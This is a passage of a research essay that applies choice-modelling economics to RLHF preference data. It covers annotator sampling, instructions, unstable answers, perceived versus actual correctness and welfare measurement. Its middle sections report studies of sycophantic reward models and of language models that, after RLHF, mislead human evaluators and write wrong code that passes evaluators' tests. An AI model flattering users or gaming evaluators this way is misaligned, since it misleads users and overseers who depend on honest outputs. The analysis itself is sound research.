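In the YouGov survey, respondents chose between a language model's ordinary answer and the three responses selected to differ in values. Americans picked the ordinary answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, so it would have looked far more popular in an all-American pool than in an all-Indian one. Some of the difference may come from translation, because most respondents outside the United States read translated responses. Among people who picked one of the other three, the distribution of values was much the same in every country. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, don't bring out the national differences that surveys about God or abortion do.

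PRISM shows that groups rank language models differently. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people, so large shifts in small regional groups are weak evidence that tastes differ by region.

They then tested what happens when one group chooses for everyone. They repeatedly drew people from the American sample, took the language model that these people rated highest on average, and checked how other Americans had rated it. Groups of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. The models chosen by groups of 100 white participants got a higher average rating from the whole sample than those chosen by representative groups, but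 a lower one from non-white participants. An average over the whole population can hide such a loss, so a developer would have to check each group to see it.

These groups chose among finished models, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on different groups' ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, drawn from one common set. They then trained seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. Models trained on the paired groups' ratings differed by 3.4 percentage points for gender, 5.0 for politics and 4.7 for ethnicity, on measures of toxicity or emotional awareness.

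Those figures compare pools made up entirely of one group or the other. If the effect is proportional to the mix, moving from an evenly split pool to one that is 80% liberal would shift the outcome by about 1.5 points. About three people rated each response, so the two groups must also have rated partly different responses, which could account for some of the gap. How the researchers handled disagreement appears to have mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than replacing each response's ratings with the majority view.

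Demographic groups may be a poor guide to who disagrees with whom. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within each group was modest, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trained language models to predict individuals' ratings of texts, found no relevant association between the ratings and the annotators' backgrounds. However, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations of characteristics explained a substantial part of the variation in a toxic-content dataset. An earlier study of the same dataset had considered characteristics such as age one at a time and found that they explained nothing.

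If demographics explain little of the disagreement among annotators, a demographically skewed pool does little harm and weighting it by demographics won't correct much. The pool could still misrepresent users, because annotators differ from them in at least their willingness to judge text for pay. If only combinations of characteristics explain the disagreement, weighting becomes harder, because each combination is a smaller group. Five characteristics with four levels each make 1,024 groups, and a pool of about a thousand annotators would leave many of them empty.

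A newer problem with paid samples is that some answers may come from language models. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use language models to write their survey answers. Zhang and colleagues removed annotators whom they suspected of writing their explanations with AI tools. That check works only on written explanations, which they requested for just 28% of annotations in the main phase of collection. A click looks the same whether a person or a program made it. If 10% of annotators pass the task to a language model that always picks response 1, a true share of 50% for that response is measured as 55%. Weighting by age or gender won't correct this error, because these annotators have ordinary demographic profiles. The error is likely to favor the narrow range of values that language models tend to share.

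### Judging by someone else's rule

An electricity customer in a choice experiment says which supplier they would choose for their own home. Annotators often judge instead what would be good for a user they have never met, using a standard the developer wrote.

Published instructions to annotators vary a good deal. Community Alignment tells annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to disregard what the company or other people might value. Zhang and colleagues say that preference data more often follow an external rubric. PRISM's participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guideline on what makes a response good. HH-RLHF's annotators picked the more helpful response in ordinary conversations. When the prompts were meant to provoke bad behavior, they picked the more harmful response, and the developer reversed these choices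 for training. Ali and colleagues defined five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, and asked people how much they agreed that a response had each one.

Differences in instructions may explain some apparent conflicts between groups of annotators. Movva and colleagues found that responses that go along with violent or illegal requests win 14 percentage points less often in HH-RLHF, while refusals win 31 points less often on LMArena. LMArena's users were choosing between answers to their own requests, while many of the paid annotators were identifying the more harmful response. The same people could have produced both results by doing both tasks, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that LMArena's users accept more risk than paid annotators. The prompts and responses also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the annotators, their instructions and the material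 they judged.

The annotators' role also changes what a share of votes measures. Suppose 55% of users prefer response 1, and every annotator knows this. If the developer asks which response users would generally prefer, every annotator should pick response 1, and a reward model will learn that it is overwhelmingly better. The share of votes now measures how sure annotators are about what the majority prefers. A representative sample of annotators therefore matters less, because annotators can do this job well if they know users' tastes, even if they don't share them.

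When annotators apply a rule, what looks like "taste heterogeneity" can be disagreement about what the rule means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. For a prompt about a bereavement, one response might explain how to register a death and another might offer comfort. If 60% of annotators read "helpful" as informative, the first response wins 60% of the votes, even if every annotator would rather receive comfort. A mixed logit fitted to many such choices would show two groups with different coefficients. A developer who personalized the language model to these groups would give most people an answer that nobody wanted, when a clearer instruction would have removed the disagreement.

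Even repeated choices can't show whether a coefficient reflects a taste or a reading of the rule, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be perfectly consistent. The developer can separate the two by randomly assigning annotators to the original wording or to one that spells out what "helpful" means, and having both groups judge the same pairs. If disagreement falls under the clearer wording, at least that much of it came from the rule. Survey researchers also interview people before a survey starts to find out how they understand each question. Annotation projects can use the same method unchanged, because it doesn't depend on what the question is about.

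Small changes in a task can change people's answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe an experiment in which labelers marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language, with both questions on one screen or each on its own. Separate screens led people to flag more tweets, and models trained on those labels performed better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short routes driven by a vehicle that earns and loses points. People can judge a route by the points it collects or by how close its moves are to the best available, and the two standards sometimes favor different routes. Training people in one standard brought their answers close to it, even though the scoring stayed the same. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. When people applied their training to a new task, however,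 their answers no longer conformed to one of the standards, perhaps because the exercise had tired them.

Annotators may not give their personal opinions even when instructed to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it better norms. Community Alignment's instructions ask for honest personal opinions but also tell annotators that their input will shape future AI-generated content, which could encourage them to do the same.

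### Answers without a settled preference

Some answers reflect neither a taste nor a rule. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave answers that were close to random. He concluded that they had answered without having an opinion. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they may choose one option when comparing two directly but rate the other higher.

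Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both missing preferences and preferences formed on the spot in annotation data. They searched the PRISM dataset for cases where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The prompt, response and model were exactly the same in 44 of these 136 pairs. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 to the absence of any preference, as when one person scored a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

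They also used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. In three pairs of prompts, both prompts in the pair asked for the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

These results show that unstable answers exist, but they are weaker evidence of how common such answers are. In all 44 cases the score had moved by at least 15 points, so "25 of 44" is a share of the unstable answers, not of all answers. PRISM's participants also rated a response alongside up to three others, and a greeting may look better next to dull responses. A choice between two responses could be steadier than a score, because someone who gives a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to the same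 alternative both times.

An econometrician might reply that random utility already accounts for this. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, the logit estimates a mild preference for A, which seems right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people form on the spot from relevant considerations. Random clicks from people who have no preference also do limited damage, since they pull every share toward 50% but don't change which response wins.

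Ghafouri and colleagues make the stronger claim that inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, a lesson from random utility fails, because errors that lean one way don't average out. But part of the pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings and consistency would go together even if nobody's judgment was better than anyone else's. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also reverse some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Their tests found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency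 well, but a developer who drops the inconsistent annotators still changes the population by choosing to represent only people with firm views.

### When expertise is the better aim

For some tasks, representing the public is the wrong goal. Whether two drugs are safe to take together does not depend on how many people think so. If each member of the public has a 40% chance of judging this correctly, and they judge independently, a majority of 101 people will be right only about 2% of the time. It would be better to ask one competent pharmacist than to recruit a larger and more representative sample, which would be right even less often.

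Expert judgment can also protect people who aren't in the conversation. Kirk and colleagues note that some preferences conflict with the person's own interests or with other people's, and ask whether there are limits to legitimate feedback. Movva and colleagues applied one such limit to data from LMArena, whose users often voted against refusals and in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples raised the resulting reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing its overall performance. A dataset meant to represent those users faithfully would have included their original votes. Relabeling replaced the users' preferences with the developer's judgment about what a model should do, which is defensible for dangerous requests but would be hard to justify for preferences about humor.

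Judging responses to many requests requires both expert knowledge and personal preferences. An oncologist knows how often a treatment works and how often it causes nausea, but has no special authority on how much nausea a patient should accept for a better chance of recovery. In choice experiments about medical treatments, specialists therefore supply the success rates and side effects that appear in each option, and patients say which option they would take. A developer could similarly have specialists check the claims in two responses, then show their findings to a sample of the model's users and ask which response they would rather receive.

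## Perceived quality and actual quality

In a choice experiment, the researcher writes on a card what each option offers. If the card says a contract lasts two years, the customer doesn't have to work out its length and only has to decide how much they like it. In ordinary annotation, nobody tells the annotator whether an answer is correct. The annotator has to judge that from the text and what they already know, so their choice depends on perceived quality, meaning how good the answer seems to them.

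### What an annotator can find out

Economists have a standard way to classify products by whether and when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, credit the basic version to Phillip Nelson. In 1970 Nelson separated search goods, such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they discover by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after consuming them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the repair was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry about this after the repair is done and paid for.

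A survey of the early research, *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), recommends applying the terms to attributes rather than to whole goods. That suits language-model responses, which usually have attributes of several kinds.

| Part of a response | When an annotator can judge it | Kind of attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Style, tone, length | While reading | Search |
| Whether code gives the right output | After running it on enough inputs | Experience |
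| Advice on which television to buy | After buying the television | Experience |
| A factual claim | At once, if they know the subject or can look it up | Search for some annotators, credence for others |
| Whether a recommended medical test is necessary | Often never | Credence |

A choice experiment turns every attribute on the card into a search attribute, meaning one that people can assess before they choose. Real electricity customers learn how reliable a supplier is by experiencing its power cuts, but a researcher can print the expected number of cuts next to the price.

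### Learning the value of cues

Let $q$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ stand for the cues that the annotator can see, such as confident wording, length or citations. An annotator who can't check the answer can still choose by how likely it is to be correct given those cues:

$$U = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[q \mid c] + \varepsilon .$$

The reward model then learns $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[q \mid c]$, which is the value of the cues.

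Suppose confident answers are correct 80% of the time and hesitant ones 50% of the time, annotators know this, and $\gamma = 4$. A confident answer then has an expected utility of 3.2 and a hesitant one 2.0. The difference is 1.2, so the confident answer wins 77% of comparisons, whichever answer is right.

| Confident answer | Hesitant answer | Confident answer wins | It would win if annotators knew which were correct |
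|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 77% | 50% |
| Right | Wrong | 77% | 98% |
| Wrong | Right | 77% | 2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 77% | 50% |

A reward model that assigns a score of 1.2 to confident answers and 0 to hesitant ones reproduces these choice probabilities exactly. It also scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one. Testing on held-out choices won't reveal this error, because no model could predict the choices better, even if it were given the correct answers.

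When correctness is an omitted attribute, annotators perceive it but the model leaves it out, so a more capable network can help. In this example, annotators don't perceive it. If an analyst added the correctness of every answer to the model, the coefficient on correctness would be zero. The analyst might conclude that annotators don't care about correctness, although they care about it a great deal.

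The annotators are sensible to favor the confident answer, because when exactly one of the two answers is right, it is the confident one 80% of the time. Their mistakes are concentrated in the other 20%, where the hesitant answer is right, and occasional checking may not be enough to correct them. If annotators verify a share $v$ of these pairs, the right answer gets a majority only once $v$ exceeds about 36%.

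How well a cue indicates actual quality also depends on the language model that wrote the answers. If the model learns to write every answer confidently, confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence and agreement

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an experiment on the effect of confidence. They had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they asked the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the authors checked a subset. The figures exclude refusals.

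| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The authors found them in |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' order is the reverse of the authors'. The authors seem to have checked only 50 or 60 responses in each style, so their order could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for that. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but that evidently wasn't enough.

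General impressions affected the crowdworkers' judgments of fact too. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a response written for a different prompt, the workers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, although irrelevance doesn't make a claim false.

Agreement with the user may be another cue. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then fitted a logit model to the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

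Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an assistant released in 2023, scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that gap probably reflects detail, since the endorsements gave reasons and the bare corrections didn't. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than endorsements, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues made the test deliberately severe by choosing each endorsement from 4,096 attempts as the one another reward model scored highest.

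A feature such as "matches the user's beliefs" doesn't distinguish flattery from agreeing with a user who is right, which is good behavior. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two by having a language model grade both the user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the claim, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

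| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and it is often strongest where agreement was deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data can still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. Agreement is a good cue as long as users are mostly right, and a network that can't tell which claims are valid will reward it everywhere. The LMArena figure may be large simply because voters there judge responses to their own claims, and someone with a mistaken view will think that a response agreeing with it is correct.

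Newer models still agree when they shouldn't, but annotators may not be the direct cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people misjudged a language model's answers before and after the model was trained on a reward meant to imitate human judgment. In one task, the model argued for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

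| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from LMArena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, people's judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests per problem | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models' true accuracy barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier.

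In the programming task, passing an evaluator's tests became a less reliable sign of correctness. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

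Both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time on the reading questions before any such training. More time might have helped the evaluators, but the students' ability to run the code didn't prevent the decline.

### Close differences and hidden ones

An even vote can mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that annotators miss. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, expresses this by writing the log-odds of choosing A over B as

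$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that annotators would find after full deliberation. Attention, $\beta \ge 0$, is how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default, $\eta$, covers habits that favor a response regardless of its quality, such as picking the first one or the better formatted one. (This $\beta$ is a single number for each pair, unlike the list of taste coefficients in a logit.)

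Suppose A wins 52% of the votes, which is a log-odds of 0.08. At least three very different explanations fit exactly.

| Explanation | Default $\eta$ | Attention $\beta$ | True difference $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are almost equally good | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| A is much better, but annotators hardly notice | 0 | 0.02 | 4 |
| A is much worse, but its format attracts votes | 2.08 | 0.5 | −4 |

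Xing proves that, for any rewards and any levels of attention, setting each pair's default to its log-odds minus $\beta\Delta$ reproduces all the observed choice probabilities. Collecting more comparisons or training a larger network therefore can't separate reward, attention and default habits without some further restriction.

The problem resembles the one with taste and scale, but it is more serious. Scale doesn't change how a person ranks the responses, whereas attention that varies from pair to pair can make the fitted ranking wrong, even without any default habits.

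Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. C is a garbled copy of B, so the difference between them is obvious, while A takes another approach and is hard to compare with either. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. The better response wins most comparisons in every pair. But when all pairs are equally common, a fitted logit ranks responses by their average win rate, so it places B, at 64%, above A, at 60%. These numbers are from one version of Xing's example, in which B also ranks above A.

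A single reward per item fits only if the log-odds of A over C equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Xing tested this on 15,001 LMArena votes between 32 language models. Departures from this additivity made up 4.2% of the weighted variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise, a statistically significant but small excess. The excess weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and annotators could produce the same pattern, as people with different tastes did in the descriptions of Paris, so the test is evidence against a single score per model but not specifically for inattention.

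Xing suggests recording response times. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so the times gave information about the size of the difference that single choices didn't. Those differences were visible, but an annotator who overlooks a factual error sees the pair as a tie and may take just as long over it as over a real tie.

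Deliberately changing attention is more promising. A developer could give one randomly chosen group of annotators a minute per pair and another group twenty minutes. If the extra time raises attention from $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ and doesn't change the default habits, the log-odds change by $(\beta_2 - \beta_1)\Delta$, which has the same sign as $\Delta$. So if the vote for A rises from 52% to 80%, A is better, and if it falls to 20%, B is better. If the vote stays at 52%, either the responses are close or twenty minutes isn't enough to find the difference.

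Slower judgments can give more information for the time they take. In Xing's model, the information that one choice carries about a small difference in reward is proportional to $\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is attention. A judgment that takes ten times as long but raises attention fivefold therefore gives about as much information as 25 quick ones.

### Survey respondents who doubt the card

Respondents in choice experiments don't always believe what they read either. Some dismiss the description, which economists call scenario rejection. For example, they might refuse every version of a proposed clean-water program because they don't think it would work. Perhaps more often, respondents replace a stated level with one they find more plausible. Outside surveys, too, travelers choose between car and train based on how long they think each journey takes.

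Such doubts distort the estimates. Suppose a customer who is used to ten hours of power cuts a year is offered a plan that promises two, and gives the promise a weight of 70% and past experience 30%. The customer then expects $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.4$ hours. If everyone discounts promises this way but believes the stated price, the researcher will understate the value of reliability by 30%.

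The usual remedy is to ask respondents what they expected and use their answers in place of the stated levels. Respondents may report whatever belief makes their choice look reasonable. But if they answer accurately, the researcher learns how much they value an hour without power cuts and can apply that value to an actual supplier's record.

Asking annotators how likely each answer is to be correct would also help. In the example of confident and hesitant answers, they would say 80% and 50%. Dividing the utility difference of 1.2 by the difference in belief of 0.3 gives the true value of $\gamma$, which is 4. The developer would no longer conclude that annotators are indifferent to the truth.

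To score a new response, the developer has to multiply that 4 by whether the response is actually correct, which evaluators' beliefs don't establish. A confident wrong answer still gets 0.8. The electricity researcher doesn't have this problem, because the supplier's power cuts are on record. Beliefs can also become less accurate after the model is trained. On the reading questions, Wen and colleagues' evaluators said they were fully confident in more of the wrong answers after training than before.

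### Supplying what annotators can't see

The most direct remedy is to tell annotators which answers are correct. For an audit of model responses, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators the reference answer with the two responses. Annotators had to put correctness first and use length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. They could also declare a tie.

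This makes correctness a search attribute, as it would be on a survey card. But because the rule puts correctness first, a developer can't tell from the choices how much clarity people would give up for a more accurate answer. To find out, the developer would have to show annotators which claims are wrong and let them decide how much the errors matter. Either way, somebody first needs a reliable answer to compare with, and requests for open-ended advice often have no such answer.

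Expert annotators already know some of the answers. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers found errors in 4% of ordinary responses, while the authors found errors in 20% when they checked carefully. Wen and colleagues' study of programmers showed that general competence is a weaker safeguard than knowing the answers.

The form of the judgment also matters. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people evaluate outputs that researchers had deliberately made better or worse. Simple comparisons recovered the intended order better than scoring against expert-written rubrics, and took a median of 1.92 minutes instead of 4.73. Comparisons evidently work well for differences that people can see, but the result is less reassuring about language-model errors that training has made harder to notice.

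Help from AI can introduce errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had filled in. When they had to correct each label they marked as wrong, they missed more errors, apparently to save themselves work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. People with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct labels. Asking annotators to justify each rejection may similarly discourage them from rejecting answers.

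Replacing annotators with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias toward agreement either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose rubrics emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

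For experience attributes, the developer can wait to collect judgments until the consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that could see product features that the customer couldn't. They trained one version on judgments made right after the conversation and another on judgments made after a simulated purchase showed whether the product met the customer's needs. A language model supplied the judgments in both cases. Then 200 people used one version or the other to shop for a product that met a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

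| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before learning the outcome, although one often led them to buy products that lacked the feature they needed. The developer could not have learned which assistant was better from such immediate ratings, however many they collected.

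Liang and colleagues argue that even imperfect simulated outcomes help, because an assistant can't improve an outcome by raising the customer's hopes. That removes one incentive to mislead, but training could still favor recommendations whose results the simulator overestimates. Outcomes also show only the results of the action the customer took. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would not have been penalized.

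Real outcomes are slower and noisier than these. If good investment advice succeeds 60% of the time and poor advice 50%, then among pairs with different outcomes, the good advice does better only 60% of the time. This noise averages out over many cases because persuasive wording can't change how an investment performs.

Waiting doesn't help with credence attributes. A patient who recovers after taking an unnecessary drug may well give the advice a high rating both before and after recovering. To correct that rating, the developer needs someone who can tell whether the drug was necessary, such as a doctor with the patient's test results.

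## Measuring welfare without a price

Even if annotators could see everything that matters about a response, including whether it is correct, a developer would still have to decide whether a change that helps a few users a lot and annoys many others slightly is an improvement. Economists face the same question about toll roads and electricity tariffs, and choice experiments let them answer it by measuring the gains and losses in money.

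### How choice experiments put a value on options

Willingness to pay for an attribute is the price increase that would exactly cancel its benefit. If $\beta_k$ is the attribute's coefficient and $\beta_p$ is the coefficient on price, then

$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_p} .$$

Train and Croissant's coefficients are 2.09 for the local utility and $-0.88$ for each extra cent per kilowatt-hour, so a customer with average tastes would pay $2.09/0.88 \approx 2.4$ cents more per kilowatt-hour to stay with the local utility. Both coefficients share the same scale, so it cancels from the ratio. Hess identifies the price coefficient as minus the marginal utility of income, which is how much a little extra money is worth to the customer.

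In 1981 the economists Kenneth Small and Harvey Rosen showed how to value a whole set of options. Let $V_j$ be the modeled part of option $j$'s utility. In a logit model, someone who always picks the best available option can expect a utility of $\ln\sum_j e^{V_j}$ plus a constant. Dividing by $\alpha = -\beta_p$ converts this into money:

$$\text{consumer surplus} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\sum_j e^{V_j} + C .$$

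This is the logsum formula. The constant $C$ is unknown, but it is the same before and after a change in the options, so it drops out of the difference. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ stays the same, which is reasonable when the purchase takes up a small share of income.

A household that can buy only from the local utility, at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, has a modeled utility of $2.09 - 0.88 \times 9 = -5.83$. An unknown company then enters at 7 cents, with a modeled utility of $-6.16$. The logsum rises from $-5.83$ to $-5.29$, and dividing the gain of 0.54 by 0.88 gives 0.62 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the right to switch is worth about $62 a year. If the newcomer cuts its price by another cent, the household gains a further 0.53 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, because its chance of buying from the newcomer is 42% before the cut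 and 63% after it.

The formula depends on how the logit treats noise, so the problem of the red and blue buses arises here too. If an exact copy of the local utility entered at 9 cents, the logsum would rise by $\ln 2$, a gain of 0.79 cents, although nobody would be better off.

A cost attribute supplies a unit, but many surveys also need an opt-out, such as "I would buy neither." Suppose two products have utilities of 1 and 0, or of $-4$ and $-5$. When people have to choose one, they choose the better product 73% of the time in both cases. If they can also decline, at a utility of zero, 21% decline in the first case and 98% in the second. The opt-out fixes a reference level, so the researcher can tell whether the products are worth having.

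Adding up willingness to pay across a population involves an ethical assumption. Hess gives a model in which sensitivity to cost varies with income, so a change in income scales a person's willingness to pay for every attribute by the same factor. Suppose a dollar matters four times as much to a poor household as to a rich one. A reform that gives the rich household $40 and costs the poor one $15 has a net benefit of $25. But when dollars are weighted by how much they matter to each household, the loss is 50% larger than the gain. Anyone who approves the reform because of the $25 net benefit is treating a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, or assuming that someone will compensate the losers. Analysts can give more weight to poorer people's dollars, but choosing the weights is a moral judgment.

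### What standard annotation leaves out

An annotator usually has to pick one of two responses that cost nothing, so the developer has neither a price nor an opt-out. A response could win 73% of the votes whether both responses are excellent or both are useless. Fang and colleagues' anchor question about whether a response is acceptable would serve as an opt-out.

The missing reference level matters less for choosing a policy than for measuring welfare. If a developer compares two policies on the same prompts, any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* shows that when training sets a fixed limit on how far the policy can drift from the starting model, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either. The developer can therefore find that policy without knowing whether it makes users a little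 or a lot better off.

Comparing improvements across prompts requires measuring them in the same unit. Without a price, the only unit left is the noise in people's choices, which can vary from prompt to prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally large. If training can't make both improvements, the developer needs to know that the medical one matters more.

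### What a pooled reward measures

When tastes differ, a pooled reward model ranks responses by average win rate, as it did with the descriptions of Paris, and not generally by average utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* and identify the average win rate as the Borda count, a score used in voting.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Assume unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. If the model predicted too low an average win rate for some response, raising that response's score would improve the fit. At the best fit, therefore,

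$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

for every response $y$, where $z$ ranges over the responses in the data. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for all of them, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people choose without noise, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's personal rankings. Someone who finds a response slightly better than the rest therefore contributes as much to its count as someone who finds it far better.

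*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Shirali and colleagues, gives an example in which users disagree about the length of summaries. A third strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. The win rates below follow from the users' utilities under the logit model.

| Summary | Users who want long | Users who want short | Users who prefer medium | Average utility | Average win rate |
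|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility and the highest reward. Its lead is tiny, but a developer who optimizes a model strongly enough for this reward will get one that writes only medium summaries. Halpern and colleagues mention a classic criticism that Borda count can favor bland options over distinctive ones that people love or hate.

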